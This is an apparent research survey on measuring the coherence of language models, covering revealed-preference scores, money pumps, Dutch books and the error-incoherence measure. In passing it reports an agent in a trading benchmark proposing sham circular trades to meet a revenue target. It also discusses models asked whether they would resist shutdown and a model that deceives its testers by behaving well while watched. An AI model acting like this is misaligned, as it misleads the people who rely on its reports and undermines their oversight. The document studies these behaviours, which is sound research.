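The gap between GPT-3.5's score of 0.997 for sharing and GPT-4o's 0.994 is too small to show that the older model is more coherent, and the prompts and settings also differed. GPT-3.5 scored exactly 1 in 81 of its 100 runs, so its average is below 1 only because of the other 19, which averaged about 0.98. When scores vary this little, even trivial differences can be statistically significant, as DeepSeek-V3's change from 0.999 to 1.000 in the table was (p < 0.01).

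The harder formats separate the small models from the large ones but don't give a stable order within either group. Qwen scores higher than Llama in four of the table's six comparisons and lower in the other two, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 score 0.994 or above throughout. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 is the newest model in any of these studies, so today's stronger models would probably score near the maximum too.

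We also can't compare models' scores across studies. A CCEI of 0.40 was among the best results in Seror's test but would have been very poor in Chen and colleagues'. Comparing each model with random choosers on the same budgets makes the scores easier to interpret, but it doesn't remove the ceiling.

### Richer tests

*Revealed Rationality* points out that the limit of two goods and 25 budgets comes from human patience, and that a language model can face many more of both. A test can also word the same budget in several ways, so that a model loses points if its choice changes with the wording. A larger test can be much stricter. In the human data that Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) use in *GARP-EFM*, with three goods and 50 budgets, only 20 of 154 people satisfied GARP.

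A test can also be stricter than GARP. Suppose an agent buys tickets that pay 1 coin if it rains tomorrow and tickets that pay 1 coin if it stays dry. With 10 coins, when rain tickets cost 1 and dry tickets cost 2, it buys 2 rain tickets and 4 dry ones. With 100 coins, when rain tickets cost 2 and dry tickets cost 1, it buys 40 rain tickets and 20 dry ones. These choices satisfy GARP, because the agent could not have afforded the larger bundle with 10 coins. But an agent that dislikes risk, or is neutral about it, would buy more of the tickets that cost twice as much only if it thought that outcome at least twice as likely as the other. This agent would have to think dry weather at least twice as likely as rain in the first case, and the reverse in the second.

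Echenique and Saito found the exact condition under which a list of such purchases fits one set of probabilities and one utility function for money, where each extra dollar adds the same utility as the one before, or less. *Revealed Rationality* turns this condition into a score from 0 to 1, like the CCEI, and notes that nobody seems to have tried such a test on a language model. An agent can fail the test because it prefers known risks to unknown ones, and some people would want an AI system to be cautious in that way, so failing would not always be a defect.

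### Training toward consistency

*Revealed Rationality* also proposes using these scores in training. A program would generate budgets, the model would choose, and training would penalize it by 1 − CCEI, without human ratings or correct answers. The CCEI suits this because it changes smoothly as the choices change, while the money pump index can jump. The CCEI can miss a violation when a bundle costs exactly as much as the agent spent, but the paper proves that this has probability zero when prices are drawn randomly and budgets are fully spent.

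Aguiar and Kashaev object that such a penalty could disturb training in unexpected ways, that someone has to decide how heavily to weight it, and that earlier research found the CCEI very sensitive to the design of the test. They instead put the theory into the training data, by generating purchases by 50,000 imaginary consumers who all satisfy GARP and using them to train Chronos-2, Amazon's forecasting model. Its errors in predicting what real people would buy fell by 31% for the next purchase and by 17% to 18% over the next five to fifteen. This shows that training on consistent choices can help a model predict what consumers will buy, but not that it makes the model's own choices more consistent.

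*Revealed Rationality* presents its penalty only as a supplement to other training. On its own, the penalty would not stop a model from ignoring what the goods are, because a model that spends half of every budget on each of two goods satisfies GARP at any prices.

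## Can an inconsistent model be made to lose for certain?

In a money pump, an agent accepts a series of trades and ends up with what it started with, minus some money. If someone could run one on an AI system, the system's incoherence would cost money. Buchanan and Foster point out that the person the system trades for would bear this loss.

### Three swaps for three cents

Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea, and will pay a cent to swap any drink for one it prefers. It starts with tea and meets a trader.

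1. The trader offers water for the tea and a cent. The agent prefers water to tea, so it accepts.
2. The trader offers coffee for the water and a cent. The agent prefers coffee to water, so it accepts.
3. The trader offers tea for the coffee and a cent. The agent prefers tea to coffee, so it accepts.

The agent has its tea back and three cents less, and the trader can start over.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) describes an academic who gets into such a cycle for understandable reasons. The options are a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers the grander title when the salaries are close and the higher salary when they are far apart. A corrupt dean charges the academic $20 for each swap.

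The pump works only if the agent treats each trade as the only one, does not foresee the later offers, and does not hold to a plan. Foresight alone is enough to prevent this version from working. Suppose the agent knows all three offers from the start, and knows that the trader will leave after any refusal. If it held the coffee, it would pay to swap it for tea, so accepting the second offer would leave it with tea and three cents less. It would rather keep the water, so it refuses the second offer, having paid one cent for a drink it prefers to tea.

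Gustafsson therefore constructs a pump that works on an agent with foresight. The agent again holds tea, and the trader announces three offers:

1. The agent can pay a cent to keep its tea, and the trader leaves.
2. If it refuses, it can swap the tea for coffee at no charge.
3. If it refuses again, it can swap the tea for water at no charge.

At the third offer, the agent would take the water. The second offer is therefore a choice between coffee and water, and the agent would take the coffee. So the first offer is a choice between ending up with coffee and paying a cent for tea, and the agent pays the cent. It could have kept its tea for free by refusing all three offers.

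An agent could still escape by planning to refuse every offer and sticking to the plan. Gustafsson objects that at the third offer this agent would keep its tea although it prefers water, and that it is irrational to choose against one's own preference. If adopting the plan changes the preference, the agent's preferences are no longer cyclic, and Gustafsson counts that as a success for the argument. But a program that reliably refuses such offers keeps its money, even if refusing is irrational. Gustafsson's argument is explicitly about which preferences are irrational, not how likely they are to do harm, and Gustafsson doesn't estimate how much a language model would lose by having cyclic preferences.

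### A pump for preferential gaps

An agent without cyclic preferences can also trade its way to a loss. Suppose it prefers a fragrant tea (A+) to a plain one (A), but has a preferential gap between coffee (B) and either tea. It starts with the fragrant tea. A trader offers coffee for it, and the agent may accept, since it has no preference against the swap. The trader then offers the plain tea for the coffee, and the agent may accept again. If it makes both trades, it ends up with the plain tea when it could have kept the fragrant one.

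The agent could also have refused either swap without acting against its preferences. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay by Elliott Thornley, argues that the agent can therefore avoid the money pump by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that has given up the fragrant tea for coffee refuses the plain tea and keeps the coffee.

Thornley proves that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance, and it reasons backward from the last one. Suppose the rule forbade choosing the plain tea and the only alternative were stale tea, which is worse than plain. Then every option after the first swap would be worse than the fragrant tea. The agent would have foreseen this and kept the fragrant tea.

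Gustafsson has a stronger money pump for gaps in preferences. It targets a cautious agent, which avoids any risk of ending up worse off if it has no chance of ending up better off. The agent holds tea, and a few cents don't settle its choice between tea and coffee. It can pay one cent to keep the tea and end the trading. If it refuses, it can pay two cents for the same thing. If it refuses again, it can take coffee, and after that it can choose between tea and coffee minus a cent.

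The agent might take the coffee minus a cent at the last step, so to avoid that risk it would take the full-value coffee one step earlier. The two-cent offer is then a choice between coffee and tea minus two cents, and the agent might choose either. Refusing the one-cent offer therefore risks paying two cents and can't lead to an outcome that the agent prefers to paying one. So it pays one cent for tea that it could have kept for free.

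Thornley's rule blocks this pump too. An agent that has refused to pay one cent will not later pay two, so it can safely refuse the first offer.

### Are there any coherence theorems?

Thornley's essay is about an argument that writers on AI safety have made for over a decade. They say certain theorems show that an agent will follow a dominated strategy in some situation unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. A dominated strategy is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. These writers conclude that advanced AI will maximize expected utility, because it will avoid such strategies. Thornley looked up the theorems they cite and found that none supports the claim about dominated strategies.

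| Theorem | Mentions dominated strategies or sure losses? | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | No | They show only which preferences a utility function can represent |
| Cox's theorem | No | It concerns degrees of belief |
| Dutch book theorems | Yes | They restrict probabilities and leave preferences free |
| Complete class theorem | Yes | It assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start |

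Money-pump arguments connect preferences with losses, but Thornley points out that they aren't theorems, because they depend on assumptions about how an agent trades. Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, so they fail if an agent can safely have gaps in its preferences. This objection doesn't affect the pump against cycles, which doesn't assume completeness.

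Some critics objected mainly to the title. One compared it to announcing that there are no voting impossibility theorems because the assumptions of the best-known one don't always hold. When a critic complained that the essay attacked an extreme position that nobody holds, Thornley replied that its target was the weak claim that an agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility will follow a dominated strategy in at least one situation. Thornley said that no theorem states or implies even that.

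Another critic argued that an agent following Thornley's rule would eventually appear to have complete preferences, because its past choices would determine more and more of its future ones. In reply to a similar comment, Thornley later said that an agent's behavior can show whether its preferences have gaps, once an observer has settled whether those preferences are about, say, drinks or whole sequences of trades.

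In an online reply, Gustafsson objects that the rule gives weight to a sunk cost. The argument is that the agent has no reason to rule out the plain tea at the second swap, since the fragrant tea is no longer available. This is plausible as a claim about rationality, but Thornley is asking what advanced AI systems will do, and a system could follow the rule simply because it loses less that way.

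Thornley's case is weaker where it assumes that the agent knows the offers in advance. *Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, uses the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either. When offered anchovy for mushroom, this person may not know whether they will later have a chance to get pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with such gaps in their preferences to make commitments that complete them. Thornley has since become less sure that advance knowledge is a reasonable assumption for predicting advanced AI. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* partially answers this concern by proving that agents with gaps can, under a suitable rule, avoid every pump that would compel them to lose, even when they are uncertain about what comes next.

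Thornley's rule also requires an agent to remember past offers. A language model that receives each offer in a new session cannot do this, so the same model could be safe from exploitation in one long conversation but vulnerable to it across several short ones.

### Dutch books

A Dutch book exploits inconsistent probabilities the way a money pump exploits inconsistent preferences. Suppose a model rates rain tomorrow as 60% likely and a dry day as 50% likely. By its own numbers, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth 60 cents, and one that pays $1 if it stays dry is worth 50 cents. A bookmaker sells the model both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one pays out, so the model loses 10 cents whatever the weather. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz stresses that the bookmaker in such schemes knows no more than the agent, which matters because losing to someone better informed would show only that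 the agent lacked information.

Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that the probabilities stated for any finite list of events fit some probability distribution if and only if nobody can construct a Dutch book against them.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turned the theorem into a score, the largest profit that a trader could guarantee per unit staked:

profit = the maximum over all bets b, with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1, of the minimum over all outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

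Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and bᵢ is the stake on that event, which is negative for a bet against it. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The score is also the smallest d such that moving each probability by at most d can make the set coherent.

In one of their examples, a model forecast a stock's next-day return, measured in standard deviations. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they come to 0.7833. A trader can buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sell a third of a ticket on the wide one. The payouts cancel, and the trader keeps a third of the difference, about 0.011 per unit staked. Raising the two low numbers and lowering the high one by 0.011 each would make the forecast coherent.

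### Betting against 15 models

Andrews and Sarkar used 100 stock-days, each being one stock on one date in late 2025. For each stock-day, they showed the model the previous 60 daily returns without naming the stock, then asked for the probabilities of 14 possible events the next day, each in a separate session. Including the variations, they collected 365,100 answers from 15 models.

Average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005 of the profit. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from August 2025, scored better than much newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the most capable models were not the most coherent on this measure. However, each model ran at its provider's default reasoning setting, so the order may partly reflect how much each one reasoned.

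The models' accuracy varied much less. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The rankings by guaranteed profit and by forecast error had a correlation of 0.91, so the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. Some of the newer models may have seen the outcomes in training, which could improve both scores. This can't explain GPT-OSS-120B's good result, because that model came out before the period it forecast.

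Coherence doesn't require accuracy. A model that is certain of one absurd outcome, such as every stock rising by exactly 150%, is still coherent. *Rethinking LLM Confidence* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) reports that common ways of estimating a model's confidence often look well calibrated but still break the rules of probability. In a well-calibrated model, about 70% of the claims given a probability of 70% are true. For example, suppose a ball is red, green or blue, and a model gives 50% to each color and 50% to each statement that the ball is not that color. Half of these six statements are true, so the model is calibrated, but its probabilities for the three colors add up to 150%.

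The guaranteed profit also depends on which events the researcher asks about. Adding events cannot lower it, since a trader can ignore the new ones. Questions that linked two stocks or several days raised it further. To check whether this was only because there were more questions, Andrews and Sarkar compared lists of equal length and found more incoherence where the events were more closely connected.

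### How the prompt changes the score

Andrews and Sarkar tested different prompts on GPT-OSS-120B. Adding an irrelevant note from the user could raise the guaranteed profit about tenfold. The largest increases came from a note saying the user felt optimistic about the stock and from one saying the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. Even a note that the user's phone battery was at 70% had a significant effect. An optimistic user might know something about the stock, but the model should then change all the related probabilities together so that they stay consistent.

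Useful information did not always make the forecasts more coherent either. A count of how many past returns fell in each range helped, but telling the model to do the counting itself made the forecasts less coherent, as did giving it the company's name or a news headline.

When the model was given all 14 questions at once, the guaranteed profit fell almost to the level of rounding error. The model can therefore give consistent probabilities when the relations between the questions are visible. Averaging repeated answers helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. Most of the incoherence was therefore a stable feature of how the model answered each question.

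Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, found a similar pattern in much smaller models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The models' probabilities were nearly coherent when the question format stayed the same. Bets that combined different formats, or a claim with its negation, guaranteed profits of up to 0.15 per unit staked.

Dragonevskiy also gives a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency between formats. Suppose half of the training text comes from authors who assert a claim and half from authors who deny it, and the two groups write in different styles. A model that predicts this text perfectly might give the claim a 60% probability after a question in one style and 40% after the same question in the other. A trader can sell the model a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 60 cents in the first style, buy it back for 40 cents in the second, and keep 20 cents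 whether or not the claim is true. More data of the same kind would not close the gap, because the style helps to predict what the author will say.

Training against a simulated trader cut the trader's profit from negations by a factor of about 100. But in half of the runs, the model became coherent by giving uninformative answers, until Dragonevskiy added a term that rewarded calibration. In the 7-billion-parameter model, near-zero incoherence mostly coincided with near-total confidence. A low incoherence score can therefore come from overconfidence, much as a flat curve could pass the sweetening test.

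### Why a profit on paper is not a loss

Nobody placed a bet in any of these calculations. Andrews and Sarkar say that the forecasts are not tradable and that the "profits" only measure how incoherent the forecasts are. A trader could collect such a profit only if the model accepted every bet at its stated probabilities.

Fees would also wipe out many of the profits. A fee of 1% of the amount staked is five times the average profit against GPT-OSS-120B, and the profit reached 1% on only 6 of the 100 stock-days. The same fee would barely matter against Mistral Small 3.2, where the average profit was about 20%.

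Whether a model can see its earlier answers probably matters even more. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that next-word prediction itself leads to sure losses when a model answers each question in a new session. Suppose A and B can't both happen, and the model divides its probability among three views:

| View | Weight | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
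| 1 | 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If the model always gives its most probable answer, its answers are 30% for A and 40% for B, as in view 1. Its answer for "A or B" is 30%, because views 2 and 3 both give that number and are together more probable than view 1. At these prices, it would buy $100 tickets on A and on B for $70 in total and sell a $100 ticket on "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel, so it loses $40 whatever happens.

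The "never" in Goldstein's title is too strong for a model that works like this. If one view had more than half of the weight, the most probable answer would always come from that view, and the answers would be consistent with each other. Goldstein also accepts that a model can avoid the problem within a single conversation, where it sees its earlier answers. This complicates Goldstein's suggestion that people could use money pumps to take resources from a dangerous AI system, since the system might keep a record of its trades.

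### Experiments with actual trades

Experiments that take a language model through a money pump one trade at a time are hard to find. *Revealed Rationality* credits Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper's *Dutch books and money pumps* (2025) with the observation that inconsistent probabilities and preferences in language models are directly exploitable. But even if a pump can be built from a model's recorded preferences, the model might refuse the third swap after seeing the first two.

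*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) comes close to such an experiment. It gives a model a task with several resources and asks which resource the model would rather have in each pair. When the answers form a cycle, it asks whether the model wants to change its preferences to remove the cycle. This tests whether a model objects to its own cycles, but the model doesn't trade.

In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a trading environment for AI agents, agents run coffee businesses for 30 simulated days. GPT-6 Astra, which had a revenue target to meet, suggested to Claude Sonnet 5.5 that each buy 30 kg of roasted coffee from the other at $1,000 per kilogram, about 33 times what consumers would pay. Sonnet declined because the deal had no economic substance, but two copies of GPT-6 Astra carried out such trades. These circular trades are not a money pump, because both sides get the recorded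 revenue they are seeking. An experimenter therefore has to know an agent's goal before counting a round trip as a loss.

### What a proper test would need

A test would start by finding triples of options on which a model's choices form a stable cycle, with each pair asked many times and in both orders. A trader would then offer swaps for a small fee. Two control conditions would help to interpret the results:

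| Condition | What the trader offers | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Money pump | Three swaps around a cycle | Losses to an exploiter |
| Ranked loop | Three swaps around options that the model ranks consistently | Losses from noise or from a habit of agreeing |
| Honest trader | Only swaps to options that the model ranks higher | A habit of refusing every offer |

The ranked loop is necessary because a model can lose money without having circular preferences. A model that tossed a coin at each offer would accept half of the swaps and pay 1.5 cents on average for three one-cent offers. Firm circular preferences should be easy to distinguish from a firm ranking. If a model followed each preference in a cycle 90% of the time, ignoring the fee, it would complete the pump in 73% of attempts. If it had a single ranking and picked the better of two neighboring options 90% of the time, under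 the Bradley–Terry formula it would complete the ranked loop in only 1% of attempts.

The honest trader detects the opposite problem, a model that refuses every offer. Such a model can't lose to a money pump, but it also misses every good trade, so avoiding losses is impressive only if the model still accepts them.

Experimenters should run each condition both with the trade history visible and with every offer in a new session. A model that loses only when the history is hidden has inconsistent preferences but can avoid the loss when it sees its earlier trades. In some runs, experimenters should also announce all the offers in advance, to test foresight.

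The experimenter should also vary the size of the fee and its place in the prompt. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) reports that some agents trading with real money declined to act because they read about a 2.3% fee before they read about the market. Without this variation, a model that responds to the fee sooner could look more coherent than another with the same preferences.

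Money pumps are a standard textbook example, so a capable model may recognize one and refuse the last swap even though its preferences are still circular. This makes it harder to compare models of different ability. The experimenter should therefore hide the swaps among ordinary trades and measure the model's preferences again afterward.

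## What share of a model's errors is random?

Cycle rates and betting scores measure contradictions between a model's answers to different questions. Researchers can also ask a model the same question many times and compare its answers with the correct one. The model may make the same mistake on every attempt, or it may be wrong on some attempts and right on others. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's total error that comes from variation between attempts.

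### Splitting error into bias and variance

Suppose a model answers two questions many times, and each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. When asked for the capital of Australia, the model always says Sydney, though the capital is Canberra. When asked for 17 × 24, it is right half the time. For each question we compute three numbers:

- The error is the average squared distance between the score and 1.
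- The squared bias is the squared distance between the *average* score and 1.
- The variance is the average squared distance between the score and its own average.

Squared bias and variance always add up to the error. The error-incoherence for a set of questions is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors.

| Question | Average score | Squared bias | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
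| Capital of Australia | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 17 × 24 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 |

The error-incoherence is 0.25/1.5, or one sixth. If the model then learns that the capital is Canberra, the total error falls to 0.5 and the variance stays at 0.25, so the error-incoherence rises to one half. The model has become more accurate and its answers vary no more than before, but a larger share of its remaining error is random.

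Statisticians traditionally use this decomposition to study training, by training a model many times and measuring how much its predictions vary between versions. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one trained model and vary the random draws that produce its answers. In some tests they also vary the worked examples in the prompt.

We can compute the variance from the answers alone, but computing the bias requires a known right answer. Whether a model should prefer tea to coffee has no right answer, so error-incoherence can't replace the cycle rate. The answer key must also be correct, and Hägele and colleagues assume that it is. If the key is wrong on a question, a model that reliably gives the true answer will appear to have a consistent bias. Mistakes in the key would account for a growing share of the measured error as models approach a perfect score.

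### Rare failures count as random

For a single question marked right or wrong, the error-incoherence equals the model's success rate. If the model is right with probability p, its variance is p(1 − p) and its error is 1 − p, so the variance's share of the error is p. A model that is right on 99% of attempts therefore has an error-incoherence of 99%, even if its failures are all the same.

A model's errors can count as mostly random even when its failures are all alike. Suppose a coding agent completes a task correctly in 99% of its runs and deletes the same database in the other 1%. Its error counts as 99% random because the agent usually does something other than delete the database.

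Switching between different wrong answers to a question adds to the variance, but how much depends on the formula. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly use a formula based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, but they also report results with the Brier score, which uses squared distances. With their settings, a model that picks one of four letters at random has an error-incoherence of about 93% by the main formula and 50% by the Brier score. If the model instead reports a probability of 25% for every option on every attempt, its error-incoherence is 0% by both. Hägele and colleagues found similar trends with either formula, but the levels are not comparable across formulas or answer formats.

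### The models and the tasks

Hägele and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 that can reason at length before answering: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open-weight Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The main tasks had answers that a program could check.

| Task | What the model does | What counts as right |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Answers multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science (GPQA) or many academic subjects (MMLU) | The correct option |
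| SWE-bench | Fixes problems in real software over many steps | Code that passes every unit test, a small automatic check |
| Model-Written Evals | Answers questions about its own behavior, such as whether it would resist being shut down | The option labeled as safe |

They collected at least 30 answers per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten sets of worked examples and collected three answers with each set. In a check with 100 answers per question, the averages over the whole test stabilized after about 30. Figures for individual questions may need more, since 30 attempts can miss a rare answer.

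On the multiple-choice exams, the researchers asked the company models for a probability for each option, so the answers could reflect uncertainty. On SWE-bench, they scored each unit test separately. If an agent's code fails the same two of ten tests on every run, its error is all bias. If the two failures vary between runs, part of the error is variance.

### Longer reasoning and more random errors

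Hägele and colleagues divided the questions into equal-sized groups by how long a model reasoned about them on average, and computed the error-incoherence of each group. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions, most steeply for o3-mini, which also started from the lowest level. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence at a given reasoning length, although the larger models were more accurate.

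The success-rate arithmetic does not explain the SWE-bench result. Tasks that took more actions also had more errors, and if all unit tests were equally hard, a lower pass rate would mean *lower* error-incoherence. A larger share of the failures on long tasks must therefore have come from tests that the agent sometimes passed.

The evidence from the safety questions is weaker. Hägele and colleagues say that the trend holds across all tasks, but their detailed results for the multiple-choice safety questions leave out the sets without a noticeable trend. They also removed the answer options from these questions and let the models reply freely. These replies had no right answer to compare against, so they converted each one into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and measured how much the lists varied. With a few exceptions, the replies varied more when the models reasoned for longer.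 In one example, which they chose because its variance was among the highest, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt when asked about being disconnected.

The trend could have turned out differently, because bias includes consistent mistakes from missing knowledge, which could easily become more common on hard questions too. One commenter left these out in calling the trend obvious, arguing that everyone makes more slips on complex tasks and that there is no reason to expect a wrong goal to appear more often.

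It is still unclear why longer reasoning should produce more random errors. Hägele and colleagues point out that small variations accumulate over a series of steps unless something corrects them, but they did not test a mechanism. They looked for signs of self-correction by counting how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" while reasoning. The count had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU a higher count went with more random errors.

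Harder questions also tend to get longer reasoning, so difficulty may account for part of the trend. Comparing longer with shorter attempts at the same question gives a similar result, though *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that this too could be a property of the questions. A larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

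### A model trained to act as an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also built a toy version of a goal-pursuing system. Its goal was to reach the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables, which curved 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another. They used a conventional program that always steps downhill to generate 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each, then trained small language models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to predict the program's next step. Each model wrote its step as a string of digits.

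In the test, each trained model started from 4,096 different points and took 2,048 steps on its own. The bias was the distance between the average end point and the bottom of the bowl, and the variance was the spread of the end points. Larger models had less of both, but bias fell faster with size, so a larger share of their error was random. Error-incoherence also rose as a model took more steps. It leveled off at a lower value for small models, which strayed from the path and got stuck.

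Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective before they could pursue it reliably over many steps. The experiment supports this only for a very simple case. All the training paths led to the same low point, so the data contained no competing goal for a model to learn. The variance also differs from that in the other experiments because it comes from the different starting points. The models always chose the most probable digit, so rerunning a model from the same point would have given the same path.

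### Averaging and voting

Random errors are easier to reduce than consistent ones. To test this, Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers. As statistical theory predicts, the variance was inversely proportional to group size, while the bias stayed the same. In the example of the two questions, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 0.25 to about 0.06 and the error-incoherence from 17% to 5%. But the total error would fall only from 1.5 to 1.31, because every group's answer would still be Sydney. Averaging is also impractical for irreversible actions, such as deleting a file.

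Users usually need one answer rather than an average, so they take the most common answer across several attempts. This can turn random error into consistent error. Suppose a model picks the right one of two possible answers 70% of the time. With 31 attempts, the majority is right about 99% of the time. But if the model is right only 30% of the time, the majority is wrong about 99% of the time. Voting then lowers the error-incoherence from 30% to about 1%, so the model looks far more coherent because it makes the same mistake nearly every time.

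*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested models on checking the steps of mathematical solutions. On one type of question about altered solutions, GPT-OSS 20B's score dropped from 76% to 32% with majority voting. If these are plain accuracies, voting alone can't explain the drop, because a model that is right 76% of the time on average must be right more often than not on at least 52% of the questions. Something else about the set-up probably changed too. Voting worked better after training on the task. A trained Qwen3-14B with voting scored 82% at locating the faulty step in altered solutions, the best result on that task.

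Voting also works less well when a model's wrong answers agree with one another. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared models with reasoning on and off, using 74,944 answers on five benchmarks. With reasoning on, a model's errors were more concentrated on the same wrong answer. But the model was also wrong less often, so the number of problems affected fell by a factor of 2.7. This result is compatible with the rise in error-incoherence on questions that take longer reasoning, because it compares the same problems with and without reasoning.

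### Is "incoherence" the right word?

The paper originally called its measure "incoherence". In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a writer with the username RobertM objects that the word ordinarily suggests much more than the measure shows. A reader who hears that capable models are incoherent will think of confused agents that can't carry out a plan. But the measure is only the share of a model's errors that is random, and a model with a high share could still make very few errors.

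RobertM supports this with two extreme cases. A broken program that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent, as does a rock. A nearly flawless model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of more than 99.9%, but this does not show that it is unable to pursue a harmful goal.

Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, accepted the point about the broken program. For the rock, the measure is undefined until someone specifies what the rock should do and how to compare its results with that. Sohl-Dickstein rejected the conclusion about the nearly flawless model, because a model with so little bias would not pursue the same unintended goal across runs or over time, and so would be safer.

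That reply is right about failures that happen on most runs, which would show up as bias, but it is less convincing about rare ones. The coding agent that deletes the same database in one run out of 100 also has a high error-incoherence, and an agent that worked toward the same harmful result in one run out of 1,000 would have an even higher one. To rule out rare failures of this kind, researchers would have to check whether the failed runs have anything in common.

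RobertM also distinguishes an inability to do the right thing from a tendency to do the wrong one. The smallest toy optimizers miss the bottom of the bowl because they follow the path poorly, not because they are aimed at a different point. Both kinds of failure count as bias, so a large bias is not by itself evidence of a wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein found the distinction unclear. He replied that trends measured in toy systems have often held in large models, and that measured trends predict the behavior of future systems better than thought experiments do.

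They also disagreed about a model that deceives its testers. Sohl-Dickstein counts such a model as a clear case of bias, since it consistently produces an outcome its makers did not want. RobertM worries that it would behave well during the test, so its few visible errors would look random. The measure can only classify errors that appear during a test.

Another commenter pointed out that variation is sometimes the best policy. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always makes the same move is easy to beat, and the safest strategy is to choose at random. If a test compared each move with one "correct" move, a player who followed this strategy would look incoherent. So would the agents that Thornley and colleagues trained to choose at random between short and long runs.

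In the discussion, one author conceded that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name than "coherence". The author also named two other kinds of coherence that the paper did not study: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt are related. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between incoherence and model intelligence as inconsistent, and say their most robust finding is that incoherence rises with longer reasoning and more actions. They still consider the results a piece of evidence that future failures may look more like accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. A commenter who defended the research thought it fair to call the results "extremely weak evidence".

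The paper does not rule out consistent failures that come from training. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into a model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what people intended. They believe their tasks had no meaningful mismatch between objective and intention. They worry that where such a mismatch exists, it will dominate the error as models improve, because a more capable model would pursue the badly chosen objective more reliably.

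### Deciding whether to try again

The decomposition is most useful to someone deciding how to reduce a model's errors. Averaging more attempts can remove the variance, but reducing the bias requires better training, better information or a different model. In the two-question example, even unlimited averaging would remove only a sixth of the error.

Researchers comparing models should report bias and variance separately, because error-incoherence can rise when variance goes up or when bias goes down. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that does not divide by the total error. This score, called outcome consistency, is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task that the agent always completes or always fails scores 1, and one that it completes half the time scores 0.

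In the two-question example, outcome consistency stays at 0.5 when the model learns the capital of Australia, while error-incoherence triples. A model that succeeds on 99.9% of attempts at every task has an outcome consistency of 0.996, so this measure, unlike error-incoherence, doesn't make a nearly flawless model look incoherent. But an agent that fails every task scores a perfect 1, so the score is informative only alongside accuracy.

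Rabanser and colleagues combine outcome consistency with other measures into a reliability score. These include how much an agent's performance drops when its instructions are reworded and whether it can predict its own failures. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks. Over 24 months of releases, the score improved only slightly, and much less than accuracy did.

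## Does a model keep the same goal over time?

Error-incoherence compares separate attempts at the same task. It doesn't show whether a model keeps to one goal during a long attempt, or whether its preferences are the same in the next conversation. Researchers use the word "stability" for three different things:

- **Repeatability:** the model gives the same answer when someone asks the same question in a new session. The usual score is the share of answers that match.
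- **Value stability:** the model ranks its values the same way after a long conversation or in the middle of another task. Researchers compare the rankings or count the answers that changed.
- **Goal adherence:** the model keeps pursuing an assigned goal throughout a long task. Goal drift is a gradual move away from that goal, and researchers score it from what the model does.

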